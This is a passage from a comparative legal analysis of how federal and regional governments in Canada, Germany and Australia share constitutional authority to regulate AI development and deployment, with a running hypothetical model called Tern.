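A ban on releasing a model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon should be valid even under the dissenters' approach if the government has test results to prove the danger. A cap on recursive self-improvement, like the one California's officials propose, would be harder to defend, because part of the danger is still a forecast and only three judges clearly accepted a reasoned fear as enough. The criminal law power is weakest for a law that only makes developers publish safety frameworks, because it prohibits no dangerous act and a court could easily see it as business regulation.

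### National concern

Parliament may also make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada, a power that includes limited authority over matters of national concern. In the carbon-pricing reference of 2021, six of nine judges relied on that authority to uphold a minimum national price on greenhouse gas emissions.

The majority required the federal government to show that the matter concerns the country as a whole, and that it is specific and different in kind from anything the provinces regulate. The provinces must also be unable to handle it, meaning that they could not set up the scheme alone or together, that one province's refusal to take part would undermine it elsewhere, and that the refusal would cause grave harm outside that province. Finally, the court weighs the national interest against the loss of provincial autonomy. Courts rarely accept new matters of national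 concern, because each one gives Parliament lasting authority.

Pelletier argued that AI fails this test because it is not single and indivisible, and because it would be difficult to show that the provinces are unable to regulate it. He is convincing about AI in general, which includes everything from scoring tenants to designing drugs. But the majority in 2021 defined the federal matter as minimum national standards for the price of emissions, which is much narrower than climate change or even emissions. The federal government could likewise define the matter as minimum safeguards against catastrophic harm from frontier models. Two of the dissenters in 2021 objected to defining matters this way, because Parliament could add the words "minimum national standards" to almost any provincial subject.

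Even the narrow version might fail the provincial inability test. If Manitoba has no frontier developer, its refusal to regulate frontier AI adds little danger for Ontario, and most of the leading models come from the United States. The Court rejected a similar argument about emissions because every province contributes to climate change, but not all of them develop frontier AI. The federal case would depend on the fear that developers would move to a province without rules.

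### What the provinces hold

Most uses of Tern in Canada would fall under provincial law. Provincial power over property and civil rights covers consumer protection and most employment, as well as contracts and liability. The provinces also run schools, hospitals and their own administrations. An Ontario manufacturer that ranks job applicants with Tern is therefore subject mainly to Ontario law, but a bank that does the same is subject mainly to federal law, because the federal government regulates employment in banking, telecommunications and a few other industries.

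Provinces could regulate development too. Training a model in Toronto is a business activity in Ontario, so Ontario could probably pass a law modeled on SB 53 under its power over property and civil rights.

Provinces have more difficulty regulating developers elsewhere, because the constitution confines most provincial powers to matters in the province. The Supreme Court requires a meaningful connection between the province, the subject of the law and the people it binds. In 2005 it found that connection in a British Columbia law that let the province sue tobacco companies for the cost of treating its residents, even though some of the companies' conduct had taken place elsewhere. Ontario could therefore make Tern's developer pay for injuries in Ontario. Its power to regulate how engineers in San Francisco use Tern before its release would be much more doubtful, as Illinois's is.

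### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The federal government tried to regulate development and deployment together in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. AIDA would have required companies to assess whether their AI systems were "high-impact" and, if so, to reduce the risks of harm and biased results. Companies would also have had to keep records and tell the minister if a system was likely to cause material harm.

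AIDA's drafters tried to stay within federal powers. Clause 4 gave the bill two purposes: to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems, and to prohibit conduct that might cause serious harm. Although the second purpose sounds like criminal law, on Scassa's reading trade remained the bill's "backbone," because its offenses punished failures to meet duties that applied only to activities in international or interprovincial trade. Criminal law therefore did not extend the bill's reach beyond that trade.

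Scassa explains why this was awkward by comparing AIDA with Canada's main federal privacy act for businesses, which also rests on the trade power. The privacy act applies when an organization collects, uses or discloses personal information in the course of commercial activity. This involves an exchange with an individual, and a court can ask whether that exchange is commercial. AIDA would have applied much earlier, while a company was designing a system. Design work is internal and may involve no transaction. Whether it counted as cross-border trade would have depended on whether the organization operated for profit and whether it had Canadian customers outside its home province or country.

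This test would have left out some developers for reasons unrelated to danger. A company with customers only in Ontario would have been exempt, but the same company with the same model would have been covered if it also had a customer in Quebec. LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a new kind of AI with up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. A nonprofit like LawZero would probably have had no duties as a developer under AIDA, however capable its models became. AIDA would also not have covered provincial governments' in-house systems.

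Parliament could avoid part of the difficulty by attaching the duty to the transaction, for instance by forbidding the sale of a model across provincial borders unless the developer had tested it during training. Like New York's original bill, this would influence development through a condition on release. It would not cover harm that occurs before a sale, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Amendments the government proposed in November 2023 made the bill clearer but did not strengthen its constitutional basis. They defined high-impact systems partly by a list of uses that included employment and health care, where the provinces have most of the authority.

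In Policy Options, Pelletier took the opposite view and called the bill a valid use of both the trade and criminal law powers. He thought it so "timid" about AI that Quebec and the other provinces would have all the room they needed to act. His opinion carries some weight because he had been Quebec's minister for relations with other Canadian governments, and ministers in that post usually defend provincial powers. It is also compatible with the analysis by Scassa, who recommended scrapping AIDA mainly because the government had consulted nobody beforehand and had provided no independent regulator. The bill's limits made it easier to defend in court but also created the gaps she described.

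### Separate federal bills in place of AIDA

The government has not tried again. Its national strategy, *AI for All*, released on June 4, 2026, contains no comprehensive AI law, and the law firm Miller Thomson considers a revival of AIDA unlikely. The strategy relies on measures that raise fewer questions about federal powers. *Canada's AI for All Strategy* (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026) lists among them $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, and a "Canada Trusted AI" certification program. If companies can choose whether to seek certification, the program should avoid the problem in *Dominion Stores*, where federal law punished a seller who had followed provincial rules.

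On June 10 the government introduced a bill on online safety. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), or Safe Social Media Act, covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship with a user. Cabinet would set the number of users above which a chatbot falls under the act, and could add smaller ones that pose a significant risk. Their operators would have to:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot produces harmful content, such as incitement to violence
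- interrupt a conversation in which a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people
- reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into emotional dependence, or encourages violence
- publish a digital safety plan

A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties, with penalties of up to the greater of $10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026).

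These rules govern deployment. They would apply to a public chatbot that runs on Tern, but not to Tern's training or internal use, or to a company that licenses the model for its payroll software. An operator could meet many of the duties with filters and instructions, without retraining the model.

C-34's constitutional basis is less explicit than AIDA's. The bill's statement of purposes mentions neither trade nor crime. Its definition of a social media service refers to "interprovincial or international online communication," which suggests that the bill relies on the federal power over communications that cross provincial borders. Its definition of a chatbot says only that it "communicates over the Internet." A court might decide that this is enough to bring chatbots under the same power, or it might treat a chatbot as a product delivered over the internet. Criminal law is another possible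 basis for the rules on violence and self-harm, but relying on it could be politically awkward. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) notes that the government's obvious answer to critics of the bill's definition of hate is that C-34 is not criminal legislation.

The bill is not yet law. On December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. According to an opposition member quoted in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), the government expects to need 12 to 18 months or longer after the bill passes to set up the commission and issue rules.

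Nothing before Parliament regulates how developers build frontier models. When a reporter asked about the risk from frontier models in November, AI Minister Evan Solomon pointed to privacy legislation, the new digital regulator, the AI Safety Institute and the proposed international board (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). The privacy legislation is Bill C-36, which he introduced on June 15. According to the AI Governance Tracker, the bill would regulate automated decisions but would not bring back AIDA.

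### Quebec and Ontario

Since September 2023, Quebec has required a business that uses personal information to make a fully automated decision to tell the person affected. If the person asks, the business must explain the main reasons for the decision. It must also give the person a chance to correct the information and to make their case to an employee who can review the result. Quebec's public bodies have similar duties. A Montreal employer that used Tern to reject applicants automatically would have to comply, but an employer whose manager read Tern's ranking and then made the choice probably would not. Tern's developer has no duties under these rules unless it makes such decisions itself.

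Ontario uses its authority over employment more directly. Since January 2026, employers with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The rule applies even if a person makes the final decision, but it gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation.

Ontario passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act in 2024 for its own public sector. The act allows the province to require public bodies, including hospitals and universities, to disclose their use of AI, manage its risks and obey limits on what they use it for. Most of the act's substance depends on regulations. Parliament could not have passed this law for Ontario because, as Scassa points out, a federal law cannot regulate provincial governments or their in-house activities. Ontario could also influence AI development indirectly by setting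 conditions on the AI systems its hospitals buy.

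## Germany: European rules, national law and enforcement by the Länder

Germany's 16 Länder (states) mostly enforce AI rules that others have written, whereas a Canadian province that regulates AI usually writes and enforces its own. The European Union (EU) wrote most of the rules that apply in Germany in its AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. The German parliament, the Bundestag, decides which authorities enforce the parts that the EU leaves to its members. Many of those authorities belong to the Länder, which have repeatedly asked the federal government to take over the work.

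### What the EU keeps for itself

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Tern is a general-purpose model, and a recruiting program built on Tern is a system. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, so no German authority can fine Tern's developer for breaking them. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

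Under the Act's main rules on development, most providers must document how they trained and tested a model, and all must publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models above its compute threshold pose "systemic risk." Their providers must also look for and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties depend on the model being offered in the EU, so they apply to a San Francisco company with customers in Berlin but mostly not to a model that its developer uses only for internal research.

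In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over some AI systems. The office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities keep responsibility for some sectors that already have their own supervisors.

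If Tern's developer offers Germans its own chatbot, the AI Office therefore supervises both the model and the chatbot. If an unrelated company builds Tern into recruiting software, national authorities supervise the software and the employers who use it. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a system, and the office must reply within four months.

Germany can add few rules of its own to the EU AI Act. The Act is meant to create a single market, so member states may not place further restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act allows them to. For example, they may give workers more protection when employers use AI and set stricter limits on facial recognition by the police.

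The Act also excludes military uses and most research done before a product reaches the market. Germany might be able to regulate a model that its developer never releases, but no court has decided this. A German cap on recursive self-improvement, like the one California's officials propose, would first raise that question of EU law, and then the question of whether the Bundestag or a Land could enact it.

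### Duties in force in December 2026

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring and policing, or as safety parts of regulated products. The technical standards and some national supervisors were not ready, so the EU postponed the rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the most consequential of the amendments to the Act. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026).

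| Rules | When they apply | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | Since February 2025 | National authorities, or the AI Office for its own systems |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 | AI Office |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | Since August 2026 | National authorities, or the AI Office for its own systems |
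| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Since August 2026 for new systems and December 2, 2026, for older ones | National authorities, or the AI Office for its own systems |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | From December 2, 2027 | National authorities, or the AI Office for its own systems |
| High-risk systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 | Mainly product safety authorities |

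The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and also systems that can foreseeably be used this way if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

German supervisors can now act against banned practices and missing disclosures, but they cannot yet require a bank to meet the Act's accuracy standards for its credit model. Even once the standards for high-risk systems apply, a company that lawfully put such a system on the market beforehand can generally keep selling the same design without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design.

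### What the Basic Law gives each level

Where EU law leaves a choice, Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, determines who makes it. The most relevant power is over "economic affairs" in Article 74, which the federal government and the Länder share and which includes industry, trade, banking and insurance.

For this subject, Article 72 requires the Bundestag to show that a national law is necessary to create equivalent living conditions across the country or to preserve its legal or economic unity. In 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this test and struck down a national allowance for parents who did not use public daycare. A law on AI models should meet it more easily, since 16 different rulebooks would obstruct trade within Germany. If the EU repealed the AI Act, the Bundestag could probably regulate frontier models for the whole country and bar the Länder from doing so.

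The Länder can pass their own laws on schools, broadcasting, most policing and their own administrations. They can decide, for instance, whether their police may use software that searches across databases for suspects. In 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that permitted such software, because they allowed a serious intrusion on privacy without requiring a serious enough reason.

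The Länder have a stronger position in enforcement. Articles 30 and 83 make them responsible for carrying out federal laws by default, and the same principle applies to EU regulations. The main exception relevant to AI is Article 87(3), which lets the Bundestag use an ordinary law to give a federal agency a task on subjects where the Bundestag has the power to legislate. Creating regional offices for the agency would require the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder governments.

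Once the Bundestag has divided the work, the two levels must generally keep their administrations separate. This ban on "mixed administration" stops a federal agency from making binding decisions on behalf of a Land authority. In 2007 the Constitutional Court held that job centers run jointly by a federal agency and local governments violated the Basic Law, and legislators had to amend it in 2010 to keep the centers. Under Article 104a, each level also pays for its own tasks, so a Land that enforces the AI Act normally bears the cost.

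### How the KI-MIG divides supervision

Germany named its supervisors in a law of July 22, 2026, known as KI-MIG (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). Section 2 makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the supervisor for every case that the law does not assign to another authority.

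| Who offers or uses the AI system | Supervisor | Subsection |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone not listed below | Federal Network Agency | 1 |
| Makers of products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The federal or Land authority that already checks the product | 2 |
| Banks, insurers and other financial companies, for systems directly connected with a regulated financial activity | BaFin, the federal financial regulator, or in some cases another financial supervisor | 3 and 4 |
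| Those who offer or use high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, courts or elections, other than Land public bodies | An independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency | 5 |
| Public bodies of the Länder, including local governments | Authorities chosen under Land law | 6 |
| Federal tax and customs authorities, for tax administration | Federal Network Agency, which needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to take enforcement action | 7 |
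| Media companies, for journalism or advertising | Authorities chosen under Land law | 8 |

The federal government chose to use so many authorities mainly because most companies already deal with one of them. A maker of medical devices, for example, can keep its existing supervisor. Media companies stay under the media regulators of the Länder, except for Deutsche Welle, the federal international broadcaster, which has its own oversight bodies.

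The independent chamber is the most disputed of the new bodies. Its three members are the president and vice presidents of the Federal Network Agency, but the law forbids them to take instructions in this role. The Bundesrat questioned whether EU law allows this arrangement, because the AI Act calls for data protection authorities, or equally independent bodies, to supervise such sensitive uses. The federal government answered that the chamber is independent enough. The opposition party Die Linke disagreed, because the same people also run an ordinary federal agency.

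### A bank, a police force and a machine

If a bank in Frankfurt uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, BaFin supervises the system because judging borrowers is directly connected with lending. If the same bank ranks job applicants with AI, the Federal Network Agency supervises that system. If the bank built both systems on the model Tern, the EU's AI Office, not either German agency, supervises the model.

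The Bundesrat wanted BaFin to supervise more of a bank's AI, including systems for managing risk or staff that are only indirectly connected with lending. The federal government refused because BaFin would have to build expertise in areas far from finance. The government also expected few borderline cases. Hiring systems are easy to tell apart from lending systems, but a system that monitors a bank's overall risk is harder to classify.

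The AI Act lists judging the reliability of evidence as a high-risk use. If the Bavarian police buy a system that does this, an authority chosen under Bavarian law supervises them. If the Federal Police use the same system, the independent chamber supervises them. The chamber also seems to supervise the company that sells it, because subsection 6 covers only what the Land's own public bodies do. If all 16 Länder bought the system, 17 authorities could end up assessing it.

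Supervisors also have less power over the police than over a bank. Section 17 exempts public bodies from fines, so a supervisor has to rely on ordering them to correct the problem or stop using the system. Before issuing such an order to a police force, the supervisor must inform the authority that oversees the force and let that authority comment. In an emergency, the supervisor can skip this step for most other public bodies, but not for law enforcement.

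The third case is a factory press with a camera and an AI system that stops the press when it detects a hand. Machinery was originally among the products in subsection 2, so the authority that checks machines, normally a Land authority, would also have enforced the AI Act's high-risk rules. The July amendments moved machinery to a different list in the Act, Section B of Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in products on that list.

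A Land authority will therefore normally still check the press, but under the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to those rules. The requirements must apply by August 2, 2028 and protect people to a similar standard. If the manufacturer also sold the press with a voice assistant that only explains the controls, the Federal Network Agency would probably oversee the assistant under the default rule, because it has no safety function.

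### The coordination center

So many supervisors could easily reach different decisions about the same system in different places. To reduce this risk, Section 5 of the KI-MIG sets up a coordination and competence center at the Federal Network Agency. The center lends its experts to other authorities that ask for help with complex decisions. It also offers training, publishes recommendations for testing systems, and tries to get the authorities to agree on shared legal questions.

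The Bundestag strengthened the center in June 2026, after trial runs with authorities and companies had exposed problems. The changes provided for a committee in which federal and Land supervisors discuss real cases. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a report by the Bundestag's digital affairs committee, describes these discussions and the center's recommendations as nonbinding. The changes also let the authorities that check machinery use the center, even though most of the AI Act no longer applies to high-risk AI systems in machinery.

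Nonbinding advice may be enough when a Land authority lacks experts, but it helps less when two authorities disagree. If the Bavarian supervisor approved the police system and Hesse's found it unlawful, the center could bring them together and say which it thought was right, but neither would have to change its decision. The federal government says it could not give the center more power over Land authorities because of the ban on mixed administration.

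### The dispute over central enforcement

The German Länder have tried to avoid enforcing AI rules. On October 17, 2025, the full Bundesrat adopted a resolution asking for the AI Act to be enforced, in principle, at the EU or federal level. In the United States, by contrast, most of the conflict between the two levels of government is over states that want to keep making AI rules.

The federal government rejected most of this in its reply of March 23 (Bundesregierung 2026). It defended what it called a hybrid approach, in which existing authorities would handle the products and industries they knew and the Federal Network Agency would take most of the rest. The government was more open to moving some supervision to the EU, and was still studying the Commission's proposal to give more of it to the AI Office. When that proposal became law in July, the Länder got a small part of what they had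 asked for.

In its March 27 opinion on the bill, the full Bundesrat (2026) warned that many separate authorities would interpret the same rules differently, examine the same systems more than once and compete for scarce specialists. It wanted the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in products too. It proposed allowing a Land to transfer supervision of its public bodies to a federal authority by treaty, and suggested that amending the Basic Law might also make sense.

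The Länder were worried about tax software, for example, which one Land develops and the others use so that officials apply tax law the same way everywhere. Under the bill, up to 16 authorities could assess the same program. The Bundesrat asked that an assessment in the Land that developed the program count for all the others, as long as they used it unchanged. The government said it would consider this, but the final law contains no such rule.

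In its detailed response, the Bundesregierung (2026) argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the medical device or toy that contains it, so one authority should check both. It also had serious constitutional doubts about letting a federal agency supervise public bodies in the administration of a Land. For the same reason, it refused to delay the new duties of the Länder by a year, since the Federal Network Agency would have had to carry them out during that time.

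The argument about products is practical, because Article 87(3) would probably have allowed the Bundestag to give product supervision to a federal agency, as it did with many other AI systems. Under the government's approach, engineers who understand a device stay responsible for it, but every authority needs access to people who understand AI. The constitutional argument about public bodies is stronger. A treaty might not overcome it, because the ban on mixed administration also limits what the two levels of government can agree to. The government had promised to examine the treaty proposal, but the final law does not include it.

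The federal government and the Bundesrat also disagreed about costs. The government estimated that the law would cost the Länder and their local governments €33.1 million a year, or about €2 million per Land, plus a one-time cost of €28,000. The Bundesrat called the one-time figure unrealistic and asked the federal government to pay. The government stood by its figures, which it had extrapolated from Länder that carry out 76.5 percent of all Land market surveillance. It also cited Article 104a, under which each level pays for its own work. The Bundesrat is more convincing about the one-time cost, because the estimate allows only €1,750 per Land to set up entirely new supervisory structures.

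The Bundestag passed the law on June 11 with the division of work largely unchanged. In an accompanying resolution, the Bundestag (2026) said Germany needed uniform supervision and should keep working toward a single point of contact for companies, as far as the federal system allows.

In the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), published on June 26, the digital affairs committee recommended that the chamber call the mediation committee, in which the Bundestag and Bundesrat negotiate over disputed bills. The digital affairs committee wanted a fundamental revision of the law. It repeated the earlier warnings about fragmentation, duplicated costs and scarce experts, and suggested basing central supervision on either Article 87(3) or a treaty.

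The full chamber did not follow this recommendation. On July 10 the Bundesrat (2026) decided not to call the mediation committee, which cleared the way for the law. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (2026) opposed mediation, while Niedersachsen (2026), or Lower Saxony, abstained, which has the same effect as a vote against because a proposal needs a majority of all the votes in the chamber. The Länder also had little leverage, because the law did not require the Bundesrat's consent and the Bundestag could have overridden an objection. Letting the law pass did not mean that the Länder had changed their minds about central supervision.

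They may get another chance to argue for it when the federal government reviews the new structure, which the KI-MIG requires by late January 2028 and again by July 2029. The first review will come too early to test the main complaint, because the rules for hiring, credit and policing will have applied for less than two months and those for AI in medical devices will still be half a year away. Federal and Land data protection supervisors, who also share enforcement of one EU law, have a much longer record.

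## Australia: national power over companies and powers handed up by the states

Germany's federal government refused most of the Länder's requests to take over enforcement of AI rules. Australia's constitution lets a state parliament refer a subject to the national parliament, giving it authority over that subject. Such referrals may hardly be necessary for frontier models, since the national parliament already has wide power over companies. It has less power over some of the people and public bodies that use AI.

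### Listed national powers and general state powers

Section 51 of the constitution lists 40 subjects on which the national parliament may legislate. The list does not include AI or criminal law in general, which is a federal subject in Canada. The states keep a general power to legislate, including on most of the listed subjects.

New South Wales could therefore pass its own version of California's SB 53, and would have less trouble than Ontario in applying it to a developer in San Francisco. In *Union Steamship* (1988), the High Court, Australia's highest court, accepted that even a remote and general connection with a state is enough for the state's law to apply outside its borders. Section 92 of the constitution protects trade between the states mainly against laws that favor local businesses over outside ones.

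The national parliament must tie each law to a subject on the list. This is easier than in Canada, where judges look for a law's main purpose. The High Court asks whether the law has a real connection with at least one listed subject, whatever else it does. In *Murphyores* (1976), the national government wanted to protect Fraser Island from sand mining, so it considered the environmental damage when deciding whether to allow mineral exports. The Court upheld this approach because trade with other countries is on the list, even though the environment is not.

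### The corporations power

Section 51(xx) gives the national parliament power over foreign corporations and over "trading or financial corporations" formed in Australia. In *Work Choices* (2006), five states challenged a national workplace law that rested mainly on this power. The High Court upheld the law by five votes to two. The majority held that Parliament may regulate a corporation's activities and business relationships, as well as the conduct of its employees and of others who can affect its business.

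The law does not have to concern trade. If Parliament can tell a company how to treat its staff, it can very probably tell it how to train and secure an AI model. Justice Michael Kirby warned in dissent that Parliament could now enter many fields the states had run, such as health and education, because corporations do so much of the work in them.

Suppose Parliament made it an offense to train a model using more than 10^26 operations without a license, and let a national regulator refuse a license to a developer with poor security. The table shows whom the corporations power would cover.

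| Who trains the model in Australia | Covered by the corporations power? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tern's developer, in a data center near Melbourne | Yes | It is a foreign corporation |
| A Sydney startup that has sold nothing yet | Probably | Its purpose is to trade |
| A state university | Probably | It is a corporation and earns substantial fees |
| An incorporated research charity that gives its work away | Doubtful | It may not trade enough |
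| Four researchers in a partnership | No | A partnership is not a corporation |
| A state health department | No | It is part of the state government |

State ownership does not take a company outside the power. In 2015 the High Court held that Queensland Rail was a trading corporation, although the state law that created it said it was not a corporation.

The gaps matter little for training. Few individuals or partnerships could afford to train a frontier model, and those that could would probably rent chips from a company. Parliament could forbid that company to supply that much computing power to anyone without a license. The gaps matter more for deployment, because partnerships of doctors or lawyers, self-employed people, public schools and police forces all use AI.

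### Communications, external affairs and defense

Section 51(v) covers "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services." The High Court extended these words to radio in 1935 and to television in 1965, and the internet fits them at least as well. Parliament could therefore ban anyone, including a partnership, from offering an unlicensed model or publishing its weights online. The power is a weaker basis for regulating training, which can happen inside one building.

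The external affairs power in section 51(xxix) lets Parliament carry out treaties, even on subjects that otherwise belong to the states. In the *Tasmanian Dam* case (1983), the High Court ruled four to three that Parliament could stop Tasmania from damming a river in a World Heritage-listed wilderness because Australia had joined the World Heritage Convention. A treaty that required governments to license frontier models would similarly let Parliament require a license from everyone, including partnerships and state agencies. The license would have to be a reasonable way of carrying out the treaty. A general promise to cooperate on AI safety would probably be too vague to support a licensing law.

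The same power covers conduct outside Australia, with or without a treaty. In 2006 the High Court relied on it to uphold a law that punishes Australians who sexually abuse children abroad. Parliament could therefore regulate how engineers in San Francisco use Tern before its release, which would be much harder for Illinois and Ontario. Enforcing such a law would still depend on the developer having staff, money or customers in Australia.

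The defense power in section 51(vi) grows and shrinks with the danger. In *Thomas v Mowbray* (2007), the Court upheld restrictions on a man who had trained with al-Qaeda, and accepted that the power covers terrorism as well as war between countries. But in 1951 it struck down a ban on the Communist Party, because Parliament could not create a defense emergency simply by declaring one. The power could partly support a license for models that can help build a biological weapon, if the government had test results showing that capability, but it could not support a license meant to prevent biased hiring.

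### Protection of state governments

Even when the constitution gives Parliament power over a subject, a national law may not single out the states for special burdens or seriously interfere with their ability to govern. The High Court established this rule in *Melbourne Corporation* (1947), when it struck down a law that in effect made state governments and their agencies use the national government's bank.

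Ordinary national laws can still bind the states. A national safety standard for all hospital AI could cover state hospitals, if one of the listed powers supported it. A law requiring only state hospitals to get national approval for their AI would be harder to defend, because it would probably single out the states. A national rule on how a state's ministers may use AI in their own decisions would be harder still to defend, because it would affect how the state governs.

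### When state law gives way

Under section 109, a state law that is inconsistent with a valid national law gives way to it, but the state law applies again if Parliament repeals the national one. The clearest inconsistency is a state law that forbids what a national law requires, or takes away a right that a national law gives. A state law also gives way if Parliament meant its own law to be the only one on the subject. Australian lawyers call this "covering the field".

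The High Court took this approach in *Clyde Engineering v Cowburn* (1926). A national labor award set a working week of 48 hours, while New South Wales law set one of 44 hours without a cut in pay. An employer could have obeyed both by giving everyone the shorter week on full pay. The state law still failed, because the award was meant to settle working hours completely.

Under the same reasoning, a New South Wales rule requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours could be invalid if a national law gave them 15 days. A Canadian court would probably let both rules stand. Australia's parliament can achieve a similar result by stating in the national law that it does not intend to exclude stricter state laws. It often includes such a clause, but the clause cannot save a state law that directly contradicts the national one.

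Parliament may also be able to shield companies from state law without regulating them much itself. In *Bayside v Telstra* (2004), the High Court upheld a national law that protected telecommunications companies from state and local charges that discriminated against them. A law protecting AI companies from state rules on model development would go further, because it would block even rules that did not discriminate against them. Such a law still seems more likely to be upheld than a similar one in Canada, where the federal parliament has no comparable power over companies.

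### Referral and matching laws

The states can fill gaps in national power by referring matters to the national parliament under section 51(xxxvii). A state parliament does this by passing an act that refers either a subject or the text of a proposed national law. The resulting law applies only in states that have referred the matter or later adopt the law. A referring state can limit the referral to a set number of years, and it keeps its own power to legislate, subject to section 109.

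Australia's main companies statute rests on powers that the states referred to the national Parliament in 2001. The High Court had ruled in 1990 that the corporations power does not let Parliament control the creation of companies, and later rulings weakened the cooperative system that replaced the rejected national law. Referrals also extended national workplace law after *Work Choices*, and by 2010 every state except Western Australia had referred power over private employers that were not corporations. Western Australia still has its own system for those employers, so one state's refusal leaves a gap in national coverage only in that state.

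The states could refer the text of an AI licensing law to the national parliament so that the law could cover partnerships and, if the states agreed, their own departments. They might also refer the power to amend that text on specified subjects. Without that power, the parliament might be unable to update the licensing rules for partnerships and state departments when training methods changed, though it could still update the rules for companies.

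Alternatively, each state can pass a law that matches the national one, either by writing out the same rules in its own statute or by adopting the national text. Each state keeps formal control, but the laws can diverge if one parliament is slow to copy an amendment.

### The gene technology scheme

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese compared his plans for AI with earlier national approaches to civil aviation and genetics, Computer Weekly reported. Australia regulates genetically modified organisms through matching national and state laws. The national parliament passed the Gene Technology Act in 2000, and the scheme started in June 2001. The act relies on several national powers, including the power over corporations. State laws cover people and bodies that those powers may not reach, such as an individual researcher.

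A single official, the Gene Technology Regulator, decides on licenses under both the national act and the matching state laws. A company that wants to grow a genetically modified crop applies to the regulator, who assesses the risks to human health and the environment, consults the states and issues or refuses the license. State ministers have no vote on individual applications.

The states have influence in other ways. The national government may appoint a regulator only if a majority of the participating governments agree. A council of national, state and territory ministers can issue policy principles, and the regulator may not issue a license that conflicts with them.

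One of these principles, from 2003, lets states set aside areas for genetically modified or unmodified crops for marketing reasons. Several states used it to ban modified crops that the regulator had found safe. South Australia banned them on its mainland until 2020, and Tasmania has extended its ban until 2029. The regulator judges whether a crop is dangerous, and each state judges whether growing it would hurt the reputation of its farm produce.

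An AI scheme could divide the work in the same way. A national regulator would decide whether a frontier model was safe enough to release, and a state could still keep the model out of its schools because teachers did not want it. But a state could not easily exclude the model altogether. Inspectors can visit a canola field, but anyone in Tasmania could download a model published in Sydney.

States can also be slow to pass matching laws. New South Wales did not pass its gene technology law until 2003, and Western Australia followed in 2006. The national act already covered most companies, so they were still regulated during the delay. The same would be true of frontier AI if Parliament used its existing powers first and then asked the states to fill the gaps.

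### From mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan

In September 2024 the national government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record keeping. One option for imposing them was a single act covering the whole economy. Two months later, the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), from a Senate committee on adopting AI, recommended that option. It also recommended that the law list general-purpose models as high-risk.

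Instead of passing such an act, the government relied on existing laws in its National AI Plan of December 2, 2025. In a reply to the committee in April, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. These include laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and online safety. They apply to many uses of AI but require little of a developer before it releases a model.

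The government also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and expected it to be running by early 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute tests frontier models and advises ministers and regulators, but the government's reply said it "will not be a regulator." It has A$29.8 million in funding over four years. By July 2026 it had begun testing frontier systems, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

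That document set out further work on deployment. The government plans a "digital duty of care," which would require technology companies to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It also plans new rules for automated decisions by national agencies.

### What changed during 2026

The government had decided to legislate before it knew of any serious incident. On July 15 it announced mandatory standards for AI, to become law in early 2027, and a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* deals mostly with large data centers, which would have to pay for their own new power supply, and with artists' control over the use of their work in training. It contains little about model safety.

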